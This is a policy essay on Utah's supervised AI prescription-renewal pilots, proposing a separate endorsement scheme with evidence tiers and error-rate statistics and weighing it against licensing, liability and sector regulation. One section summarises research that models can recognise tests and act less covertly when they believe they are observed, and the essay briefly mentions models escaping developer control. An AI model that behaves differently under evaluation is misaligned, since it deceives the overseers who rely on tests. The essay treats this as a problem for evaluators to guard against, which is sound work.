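Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust how a state rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. It used this power for Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title. The agreement lasts 12 months and allows one extension of up to 12 more. It is unclear whether the state has extended it.

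A patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle and answers the system's questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. The system also checks the patient's dispensing record on Surescripts, a national prescription network. If it finds no problem, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. If the case is complex or the information conflicts, it passes the request to a doctor. The system cannot start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew controlled drugs. Patients pay $4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026).

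The contract reduces human checking in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, so doctors were checking every renewal in advance. The article also says the company will sample only 10% of cases in the second phase, although the contract requires doctors to review them all.

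Utah has since approved other pilots. Legion Health's system renews psychiatric medicines, and the Utah Department of Commerce requires doctors to agree with it in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Nolla Health's system issues first prescriptions, but only for acne treatments applied to the skin. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that doctors approve each prescription in advance for 100 patients, then review prescriptions daily after the system issues them for another 500. In October, a third company, August AI, had approval for routine renewals but had not started.

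All of these agreements grant permission. Doctronic's contract states that it "does not constitute an endorsement or approval" of the company's use of AI. The permission itself is open to question, because a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that it was unclear whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene in the renewal pilot.

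In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The board also complained that it had learned of the agreement late (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused, replying that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor reviewed every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That was a fair answer for the first phase, but it does not apply to the phases in which the system acts alone.

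### What the first results show

Doctronic's results cover the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. The first or second doctor accepted 97% of the recommended renewals. Doctors thought the system was overly cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew.

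At these rates, the system would recommend 720 renewals in 1,000 requests. The first doctor would question about 65 of them, and about 22 would satisfy neither doctor. Acting alone, the system would have sent all 22 to the pharmacy. Many would probably have done no harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that, after about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident and Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst.

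The figures have several weaknesses. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. The second doctor looked only at renewals the first had questioned, so a second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The reviewers also relied on the information the system had gathered, so they could not know about a kidney test the system had failed to ask about.

Doctronic would have failed Legion's 98% test on either figure, although the two pilots cover different medicines and may count agreement differently. Some disagreement is normal, and the State of Utah reported in slides that doctors agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other, and that an independent evaluation has begun. At three months, the state said it did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit to patients.

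### What the endorsement would name

An endorsement body would first have to define exactly what it was assessing. For this use, an entry in its public register might read:

- **Version:** one numbered release, covering the model, its instructions, the drug list and the databases it can read
- **Use:** renewing an adult's existing prescription for any of 40 listed medicines, at the same dose
- **Setting:** clinics and pharmacies in one state, for patients whose health records the system can read
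- **Human checking:** none before a renewal, but a clinician takes any case that the system refers and reviews a random sample afterwards.

If any of these changed, the endorsement would no longer cover the product. For example, the same model with a longer drug list would need a new decision.

In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), officials decided that Doctronic should encourage patients to share their health records but should not have to obtain them, partly because the drug list already excluded the medicines for which a record matters most. But the list still included medicines for which the record mattered a great deal. The same memorandum called for up-to-date laboratory results before certain renewals of three drugs that prevent blood clots, and for a blood test for patients on a diuretic. It also proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm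 drug, from the list.

An endorsement body could avoid this by judging groups of medicines separately, as Medicare did with heart valve patients with and without symptoms. The evidence might be good enough for statins years before it is for blood thinners.

### Five evidence tiers

This scheme sorts studies into tiers by how close they come to real use, whereas NICE's tiers sort products by what they do. A riskier use needs evidence from higher tiers.

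| Tier | Study | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Laboratory test on written cases | Whether the system knows the medicines and the rules | Real requests, which are messier |
| 2 | Replay of past requests, judged against full health records | How often it makes serious errors | Whether it asks patients the right questions |
| 3 | Silent running, in which patients answer its questions but a clinician decides without seeing its advice | Errors in real conversations | Any effect on patients |
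| 4 | Supervised use, in which a clinician checks each renewal before release | Whether referrals, pharmacies and records work together | What happens when nobody checks |
| 5 | Randomised comparison with the usual ways of getting a renewal | Whether patients do better | Rare harms |

The body would make three decisions. It would allow a research-only pilot once the system had passed the laboratory test and the replay of past requests. The pilot would start with silent running and then move to supervised use.

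If the pilot went well and the developer had shown a serious error rate below 1 in 1,000, the system could get a conditional endorsement to renew prescriptions on its own. The randomised comparison would take place during the conditional endorsement.

Full endorsement would require a good result in that comparison and a serious error rate below 1 in 10,000. A less risky product, such as one that just reminds patients to ask for a renewal, might need only a replay of past requests.

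These error limits are judgements. In a million renewals, the first would permit up to 1,000 serious errors and the second up to 100. If researchers found that clinicians made serious errors in 1 of every 20,000 renewals, even the second limit would be too lax.

The evidence in the application for Doctronic's pilot would not have met the scheme's first requirement. The main study compared Doctronic's system with clinicians in 500 urgent-care video or phone consultations. Their treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases, but urgent care involves new problems, while renewals are for existing problems that may have changed. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that these data impressed the state's Department of Commerce. Testing the system on several thousand past renewal requests would have been more relevant and put no patients at risk.

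### How many cases it takes to rule out rare harm

Suppose the body counts an error as serious if independent clinicians, using the full health record, judge that it could cause death, a hospital stay or lasting harm. Wrongful refusals and wrongful renewals can both count.

If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance that one case has no serious error is 1 − p. The chance that n independent cases all have none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, evaluators need a run of error-free cases so long that it would happen no more than 5% of the time if the rate were p or higher:

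(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), which is approximately 3 ÷ p

For a rate of 1 in 1,000, n is 2,995, or about 3,000. For 1 in 10,000, it is 29,956, or about 30,000. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. A single error makes the requirement much larger:

| Serious errors found | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
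|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

The Utah pilots are much too small for this. If doctors found no serious errors among Doctronic's first 250 patients, counting one renewal each, they could rule out only error rates above about 1 in 84. If they found none among all 1,250 patients in the first two phases, they could rule out only rates above about 1 in 420. At a rate of 1 in 420, a system that renewed 100,000 prescriptions would make about 240 serious errors.

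Legion's pass marks do not solve this problem. A rule requiring more than 98% agreement allows four disagreements in 250 requests, and it counts a dispute over a vitamin the same as one over a dangerous combination of drugs. With four disagreements, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 3.6%.

A pilot may also take too long to reach 3,000 cases. If Doctronic was still in its first phase after seven months because it had not yet reached 250 patients, it would need more than seven years to reach 3,000 at that pace. Replays and silent running are much faster. A pharmacy chain that handles 1,000 renewal requests a day could supply 3,000 live cases in three days and 30,000 in a month, though clinicians would need longer to judge them.

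Monthly sampling after launch is also a weak way to find rare errors. Suppose a system makes ten serious errors in 100,000 renewals. If doctors review a random 5% of renewals, they have a 60% chance of seeing none of the ten. Reviewing 10% lowers that chance to 35%. The body would also need reports from pharmacists, patients and hospitals.

The randomised comparison cannot find rare harms either. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a serious error rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 2 in 1,000, a trial would need about 23,500 renewals in each group. But about 900 patients in each group would be enough to detect a fall from 20% to 15% in the share who run out of medicine. The trial should therefore measure benefits and common harms, and the larger replay and silent-running studies should be used to look for rare errors.

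### Why correlated errors weaken the result

The formula works only if the cases are independent, and renewals often are not. Suppose the 3,000 cases come from 1,000 patients who each made three requests. If the system misses a patient's kidney disease once, it will probably miss it again. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of cases per patient and r is the correlation between those cases. Here m is 3, so if r is 0.5, the 3,000 cases count as only 1,500 independent cases, and a run without errors shows only that the error rate is below 1 in 500. Counting one request per patient avoids this problem.

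A shared fault in the model is more dangerous because the system repeats it, whereas a thousand clinicians who make mistakes are unlikely to all make the same one. Suppose the system always overlooks one harmful drug combination, which occurs in 1 of every 5,000 requests. A random set of 3,000 cases has a 55% chance of not including that combination. The system could therefore pass and then make the same mistake for about 200 patients in its first million renewals.

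Evaluators can reduce this risk by adding a separate set of cases with known dangerous combinations, recent hospital stays and conflicting records. They should report these results separately, because the cases are deliberately harder than ordinary requests. The added cases help only with dangers that somebody has thought of. Repeating one case 3,000 times does not help, because it still tests only one situation.

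### When the developer replaces the model

A randomised trial would probably outlast the model version it began with, since ChatGPT Health changed models within months and NHS evaluations of AI need at least two years.

Doctronic's contract names no model version. Its safety plan says that results from patients will feed back into the system's training, and a co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after doctors called some refusals overly cautious. That change might help patients who were wrongly refused, but it may also lead the system to approve more unsafe requests. Results from before the change would not show whether it did.

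Under the illustrative scheme, the developer would have to keep the endorsed version running until its replacement had passed two checks. Evaluators would first run both versions on the same 30,000 past requests. If the versions gave different answers in 600 cases, clinicians would need to judge only those 600, because they would already have judged the shared answers in the rest. The new version would then run silently on 3,000 live requests. If its serious error rate was no worse than the endorsed version's, the trial could continue with the new version, and researchers would record which version each patient had used.

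These checks cannot show how people will respond to the new version. If it asks more questions, for example, more patients might give up before the end. Evaluators should compare how many patients finish with each version, and repeat part of the trial if that number changes much. If a developer needs to fix a security flaw immediately, a clinician would check every renewal until the fixed version had passed.

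### Test questions that the model has already seen

A good test score can mislead if the questions, or very similar ones, were in the model's training data. In an experiment published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025, Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct answer in questions based on medical exams with "none of the other answers". The accuracy of six models fell by between 9 and 38 percentage points. This suggests that the models relied partly on familiar patterns, though it does not prove that they had memorised the questions. The models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

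The endorsement body should write its own cases or draw them from patient records created after the model's training ended. It should keep them secret and retire them after a few uses. Cases that the developer's doctors have reviewed, like those in Utah, should not count as a fresh test if the developer also uses them to improve the system.

It is hard to keep the test questions secret when the model runs on the developer's servers, because the developer receives every question that evaluators send. A contract can forbid the developer from training on the questions, but the endorsing body would find it hard to check compliance. The body could insist on running the test on computers that the developer does not control, but some developers would refuse.

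### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish test transcripts from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Later that year, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models were less likely to act covertly when they believed they were in a test. Neither study involved prescriptions, and a model has no obvious reason to renew them more carefully in a test, but it could learn during training to take more care with anything that looks like one.

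Silent running is the best safeguard because the requests are real. The system's instructions must not reveal that a clinician will make the decision. Evaluators can then compare the system's error rates in silent running and on written cases. If it does much better on the written cases, they should disregard its score on those cases.

They could also send in unannounced test patients once the system was working alone, but this would be difficult. Doctronic requires proof of identity, a photograph of the medicine and a matching dispensing record, so a convincing test patient would need help from the identity checker and the prescription network. Each extra organisation involved makes it more likely that Doctronic will find out.

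### Who chooses the comparator

Utah's memorandum shows that an assessment of Doctronic's system depends heavily on the comparator. It says that emergency doctors, pharmacists and telehealth companies often renew prescriptions without seeing a full health record. The system has about as much information as some of these services. But the memorandum also says that a pharmacist may know the patient and that an emergency doctor can examine them. The system has much less information than a family doctor with ten years of notes.

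A developer could choose whichever comparison suits it. ASCO AI in Oncology reports Nolla's statement that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. That figure does not show how often clinicians agree with each other or whether patients' skin improved.

The endorsement body should therefore set the comparator and the main outcomes before the study begins. In the randomised trial, researchers could offer the AI system to half the patients and leave the other half to renew their prescriptions as they normally would. Some in the second group would see their own doctor, some would use a telehealth company, and some would stop taking the medicine. The group would include people without a regular doctor, who make up 22% of Utah's adults by one estimate cited in the memorandum.

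The trial's result would still depend on where it was run. A system that helps in a county with no doctors might add nothing in a city where patients can get same-day renewals, so the body would need to limit the endorsement to settings like the trial's or run the trial in several kinds of setting.

### Advertising one endorsement for another use

Doctronic's contract forbids the company from mentioning the agreement in advertising or the media without the state's written approval. It also excludes the company's other services. The restriction is useful because the same website hosts a general medical chatbot, which the company says tens of thousands of people use every day. A visitor who hears that Utah lets Doctronic renew prescriptions could easily conclude that the state has also approved the chatbot's advice on chest pain.

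News reports can spread the same misunderstanding even if the company does not. ASCO AI in Oncology reported that Nolla had "received regulatory approval", although Utah describes such agreements as temporary relief from its rules. Utah says on its web page that it does not endorse any product, yet it calls renewals "safe, routine requests" when the pilot is meant to test whether they are.

Under the illustrative scheme, a developer could advertise the endorsement only by quoting the full register entry, which would include the version, use, setting, level of checking and one sentence on what the evidence does not show. The body could suspend the endorsement if the developer broke this rule. It would have little power over journalists, resellers or a salesperson in a private meeting, so buyers would have to check the register themselves.

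### Who pays and who analyses

The developer would pay the endorsement body a fixed fee, whatever the result. The body would choose the evaluators, so developers could not shop for a lenient one.

Patients' fees would not cover the cost. At Doctronic's $4 each, 30,000 renewals bring in $120,000. If an independent clinician's review costs $10 per case, reviewing them all would cost $300,000, not including a trial. A large developer could afford this, but the body would need public money to assess open models and small developers' systems. The body could later recover some of the cost through a small charge on each renewal by an endorsed system.

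A university or another research organisation would hold the data, analyse them under a plan published in advance, and publish the results without needing anyone's consent. The multiple sclerosis scheme lost its first monitoring team over data access and publication rights. The developer would get 30 days to correct factual errors and ask for trade secrets to be removed, but the body would decide which details were secret.

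### When the endorsement lapses

A conditional endorsement would last 18 months. The body could extend it once, by six months, if the trial had already recruited most of its patients. It would lapse automatically if:

- the period ended without an exit decision
- the developer changed the version without passing the checks
- the operator stopped sending data
- the number of serious errors passed a limit that the body had set at the start.

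Eighteen months is ambitious, given the NHS's experience. The body would therefore have to agree the trial with clinics during the pilot, so that recruitment could begin on the first day.

Utah's contract already has a firm end date, after which the state's protection stops, and the state can cancel it at any time. But the contract does not specify what results would justify moving to the next phase or making the arrangement permanent, so outsiders cannot tell beforehand what would lead officials to stop the pilot.

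If the endorsement lapsed, a clinician would go back to checking each renewal before it left the system, and patients would keep getting their medicine. Withdrawing the endorsement would therefore be easier than withdrawing a cancer drug. Returning to manual checks would work only if enough clinicians were available. At five minutes each, 10,000 renewals a month would take about 830 hours. A clinic that had dismissed the staff who used to do this work could not resume it immediately, so the operator would have to show in advance how it would cover those hours.

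### Use without a single payer

The United States has no equivalent of the NHS to act on an endorsement, so it would matter only if several kinds of organisation used it.

Hospitals, clinics and pharmacy chains could sign contracts that require them to pay only for the version and use endorsed in the register. Payment would then end automatically if the endorsement lapsed. Health insurers could cover the renewal fee for endorsed systems. Medicare could do this for older patients, and private insurers might follow, though some have treated a conditional decision as a reason to refuse coverage, as with the Alzheimer's antibodies.

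Malpractice insurers could charge less for use within an endorsement, or decline to cover use outside it, but they would first need to know who was responsible for an error. Doctronic's terms of service said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. Utah's memorandum proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals, and the state's slides later listed changes to clarify liability. An endorsement body should refuse any product whose terms disclaim liability for malpractice, because the developer would otherwise benefit from the public's trust without paying for the product's mistakes.

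Professional boards could tell doctors and pharmacists that relying on an endorsed system is acceptable practice within the terms of its register entry, and that outside those terms they must check the renewal themselves. Utah's contract protects doctors from state discipline for being the named prescriber on the system's renewals, but it does not specify when a pharmacist should question a renewal. Boards are more likely to give such guidance if they helped set the standard. Utah formed a joint working group with its medical board only after most of the board's members asked the state to suspend the pilot.

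## One gate, two decisions or none

The prescription scheme assumes that the model is already on sale. Congress is now debating the separate question of whether anyone should have to approve that sale. Some legislators want to require a strict licence before release. Other people would have no gate and rely on disclosure and lawsuits, or would leave AI to the regulators of medicine, finance and aviation. Separating permission from endorsement is an alternative to all of these.

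### A strict licence before release

In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to grant and revoke licences for any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) quotes him alongside Markus Anderljung and colleagues, who proposed a licence to deploy a frontier model widely and perhaps to develop one. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of the newest bills, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing, under a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Schiff argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves and had failed.

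A regulator has the most power over a company before the product goes on sale. The AI Now Institute finds that drug companies comply with the FDA because it controls their entry to the market, and that the agency is much less effective once a drug is on sale. The difficulty of withdrawing cancer drugs supports this. A licence also makes companies produce evidence they would otherwise have no reason to collect. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would start oversight even earlier, by having developers submit a risk assessment before a large training run. Regulators might eventually have to approve the run itself as well as the later release.

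It is hard to set one standard for a product with thousands of uses. Suppose a model makes a serious error in 1 of every 500 prescription renewals but writes good appointment letters. Requiring it to be safe for prescriptions would keep it off the market even for letters, but a licence that ignored prescriptions would not help a clinic decide whether to use the model for them. The AI Now Institute concludes that FDA-style review fits finished applications best, because reviewers of a base model would have to identify all its possible harms in advance.

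Supporters can reply that a licence only needs to cover catastrophic dangers, which the current bills focus on. That is a good answer, but someone else would still have to decide whether the model is fit to renew prescriptions.

### Disclosure and liability without a gate

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarises the laws of California, New York and Illinois as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has drafted a statute that would set uniform national rules for developers. States would keep control over how people use AI, and ordinary negligence law would still apply.

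The first version of the FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, took a similar approach. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, lists public descriptions of models, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with requirements that depend on the developer's size. The revised bill has no binding federal safety standards, but Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the government block dangerous models.

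The case for relying on liability is that a court judges harm that has happened, whereas a licensing agency has to predict it. The developer usually knows most about its own model, and the prospect of paying damages gives it a reason to use that knowledge. Relying on liability also avoids the wait for an official's approval.

Voluntary standards can also have legal force. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without one. A developer that skipped a cheap and widely recommended safety test could lose a lawsuit on the same reasoning, even if its competitors skipped it too.

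Liability works less well for very large harms, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and its developer has $10 billion in assets and insurance. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer can expect to pay only $100 million. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only up to $100 million on prevention, a tenth of the expected damage. American law already allows such a gap for nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps operators' liability at the amount of insurance available to the industry.

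Small harms may be hard to remedy in court. Someone who loses a week's benefits because of an AI error may be unable to prove what caused the loss, or a lawsuit may cost more than the lost benefits. In October 2026 a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

An endorsement could weaken lawsuits if courts treated it as proof of reasonable care. Kierans and colleagues expect thorough documentation to reduce a responsible developer's liability, and California's SB 813 would have given certified developers some legal protection. But the protection is not automatic. The AI Now Institute points out that drug companies remain liable for harm after the FDA approves a drug, and the tugboat case shows that following common practice is not always a defence.

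This objection would prove right if judges began dismissing claims because a product was endorsed, even when the developer knew about the fault. Smaller settlements for endorsed products than for unendorsed ones with the same fault would also support it. Legislators could prevent much of the problem by stating that a court may consider an endorsement as evidence but not as a complete defence. Courts should disregard the endorsement if the developer hid relevant results from the body that issued it.

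### Leaving AI to sector regulators

In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) prefers to apply existing laws to AI within each industry. A medical regulator knows what a dosing error does to a patient, and a bank supervisor knows how lenders made decisions before they had AI. Both regulators also have inspectors and legal powers. Aviation software makers already have to document their work throughout a program's life so that regulators can audit it.

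This works best if the product has a stated purpose and the regulator wants to act. Otherwise, the regulator may not step in. The FDA, for example, does not plan to intervene in the Utah pilots. A sector regulator also has no obvious responsibility for a model before anyone has chosen a use for it.

Lorica says he thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely, and much of the disagreement depends on that estimate. If he is right, a release gate would delay useful products for little gain. He also doubts that legislators can define what they want to stop. For example, a ban on self-improving AI might or might not cover a coding agent that makes training more efficient.

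Someone who prefers sector regulation could still accept endorsement. NICE is a sector body, and a medical body is better placed than a general AI agency to judge prescription renewals. The two approaches differ mainly on whether a model must meet any conditions before it reaches the sectors.

### What a second decision adds

The AI Now Institute comes close to arguing for two decisions, though it takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency. It favours reviewing applications for effectiveness as well as safety, and describes doctors and insurers as a second line of defence when the FDA is not rigorous enough. Medicare and several hospitals filled that role with aducanumab.

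| Approach | Before a model goes on sale | Before it renews prescriptions alone |
|---|---|---|
| Strict licence | A regulator approves the model | No further decision, unless the licence covers this use |
| Two decisions | The developer meets safety conditions | An independent body judges the evidence |
| Disclosure and liability | The developer publishes its risk assessments | No decision, but an injured patient can sue |
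| Sector rules | No decision | The medical regulator decides, if the system is within its powers |

If the decisions were separate, a developer could sell the model for letters without showing that it can handle prescriptions. Expensive studies would be needed only for uses in which errors do serious harm. After a bad result, the body could end the endorsement for prescriptions while the model stayed on sale for everything else.

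The first advantage depends on buyers noticing that an endorsement is missing. The surveys of patients and doctors suggest that many would take permission to release as a recommendation. A public register helps only if hospitals, insurers and professional boards check it.

The cost of evidence could favour large firms. In the prescription example, clinicians' reviews cost $300,000. A company with a million renewals a year could recover this in one year by charging 30 cents per renewal. A company with 30,000 would have to charge $10, more than twice Doctronic's fee. Belfield argues that compliance would be a small part of the cost of building a frontier model, and only a few companies can afford to build one. That may be true of rules on release, but the companies that seek endorsement would include small firms that adapt someone else's model.

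A strict licence could have the same effect. The AI Now Institute considers the FDA a clear example of how regulatory hurdles reduce competition. To test the objection to endorsement, researchers could compare small and large firms whose products have similar error rates. If the small firms applied less often, or withdrew because they could not pay for a study, the scheme would be favouring size over quality. A low share of endorsements for small firms would not be enough to show this, since their products might be worse. Public funding for shared test cases and for measuring current practice would lower costs for all firms.

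Endorsement could also become a licence in practice. If no insurer would cover an unendorsed system, a developer could be free to sell it but find no buyers. Some private insurers reportedly refused to cover the Alzheimer's antibodies because Medicare had attached conditions to covering them. But systems can also be bought without endorsement. British ministers are paying for chest X-ray software that NICE has restricted to research.

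The best evidence on this would come from products that the body has not yet assessed. If hospitals avoided only the products it had rejected, the scheme would be working as intended. If they also avoided products that were waiting for a decision, a backlog would have the effect of a ban. Another warning sign would be if developers delayed a model's general release until it had an endorsement for one use. The body could reduce the risk by setting deadlines for its decisions and by listing products as "not assessed" separately from those it had rejected.

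### Harm to people who never chose the product

Endorsement influences people who buy and use a product for its named purpose. It does not restrain someone who uses the same model to attack a hospital's network or make a biological weapon, because the attacker does not need an insurer or a professional licence. The victims may never have used the model. A model could deserve its endorsement for prescriptions and still be dangerous because it can help with such attacks.

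EU law reflects this difference by setting separate duties for high-risk uses and for the most powerful models. Kierans and colleagues explain that the duties for models depend on capabilities, which the law presumes to be high if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A model's capabilities can cause harm before any sale, for example if the model escapes its developer's control or someone steals it.

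Endorsement therefore cannot replace safety conditions on release. Those conditions might include testing whether the model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, protecting it against theft, and having a working way to shut it down. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu, describes a bill aimed at the last of these. The bill would apply to the largest developers regardless of what their customers did with the model.

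The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House, goes further. Hashim and colleagues report that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use. The commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. Legislators can therefore combine a gate with liability, as this draft does. Most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months.

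The argument from third-party harm does not require approval for every model. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a law that would require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). Under that law, a developer might release most models without waiting for a decision.

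Endorsement can protect some third parties. The agency, not the person claiming benefits, chooses the AI system. An endorsement body can count wrongly refused claims before it recommends the system, and the agency can decline to buy it. Release rules would probably miss this harm. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) sets the same high threshold for a catastrophic risk as California's SB 53. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* criticised that version for revealing a great deal while allowing action only on large events.

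A government could use endorsement as an excuse for weak release rules by arguing that somebody will check the important uses later. Researchers could test for this by looking at whether pre-release tests became shorter or thresholds looser after endorsement began, and whether officials cited endorsement as a reason. Experience in medicine so far gives little support to this objection, because it is unclear whether the reformed Cancer Drugs Fund caused the thinner evidence that later reached NICE.

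Opponents of release rules in Washington have not needed this excuse. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson warned Congress to "not smother American innovation" and that President Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. An endorsement body could help protect the release rules by refusing to assess any model whose developer had not met them.

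### Whether American law allows a licence

A federal agency could not decide on its own to license models. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorize agency decisions of great economic and political importance. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that a licensing scheme would need a new Act of Congress. It also warns that the usual rulemaking process may be too slow for AI.

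Even with an Act, developers could argue that a licence violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Protection may differ for each part of a model. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to export his encryption software, and the courts treated the code he had written as speech but did not extend this to object code, the version that instructs a machine. Mark and Scher think training algorithms are likely to have protection because engineers read and discuss them, while a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) are more like object code. They expect courts to protect text that a person produces with a model as that person's speech.

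Bernstein's case is not binding precedent, and the Supreme Court has not settled whether software or a model's output is speech. An opponent of licensing could argue that a language model's function is inseparable from its expression because its function is to produce language.

If the First Amendment does apply, a licence would be a prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before anyone speaks. Courts can accept a licensing scheme of this kind if it has four safeguards:

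- clear standards for approving or refusing
- prompt decisions
- review by a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

The Senate proposal would provide the third by letting companies challenge a decision in federal court. A law that copied the secrecy of the current White House framework would make the first hard to provide.

The government would also have to justify the restriction. If a safety test restricts a model regardless of what the model says, the rule must be substantially related to an important government interest. If the test targets particular content, such as instructions for a biological weapon, the interest must be compelling and the rule narrowly tailored to it. Mark and Scher think a rule could meet even this stricter standard. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups certain kinds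 of training, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Courts may be more easily persuaded by the risk of biological weapons than by the risk of losing control of AI.

Both authors favour restricting dangerous models, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI development. But they advise legislators to assume strong First Amendment protection, so they have not based their case on the reading of the law that suits them best.

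### Why advice and purchasing rules are easier

An advisory endorsement leaves the developer free to release the model and other people free to use it, so the government has no prior restraint to justify. A government can generally publish its own view of a product and decide what to buy with public money. It already has much of the necessary authority, as the budget office showed when it set rules for agencies' high-impact AI by memorandum.

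Some legal limits would remain. Officials could not use contracts to punish a developer for its political views, or threaten insurers into dropping its products. Losing bidders could challenge a purchasing decision that broke procurement law. Medicare would need a basis in its own statute to make payment depend on an endorsement, and opponents already dispute its authority to demand evidence in return for coverage.

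A law that barred clinics from using unendorsed systems might be valid, since states have long regulated who may prescribe medicines, but its supporters would have to defend it as a restriction rather than as advice. The legal advantage of endorsement therefore shrinks as endorsement becomes more like a licence. Congress would still need to pass any binding conditions on release, because someone planning a cyberattack can ignore both advice and purchasing rules.
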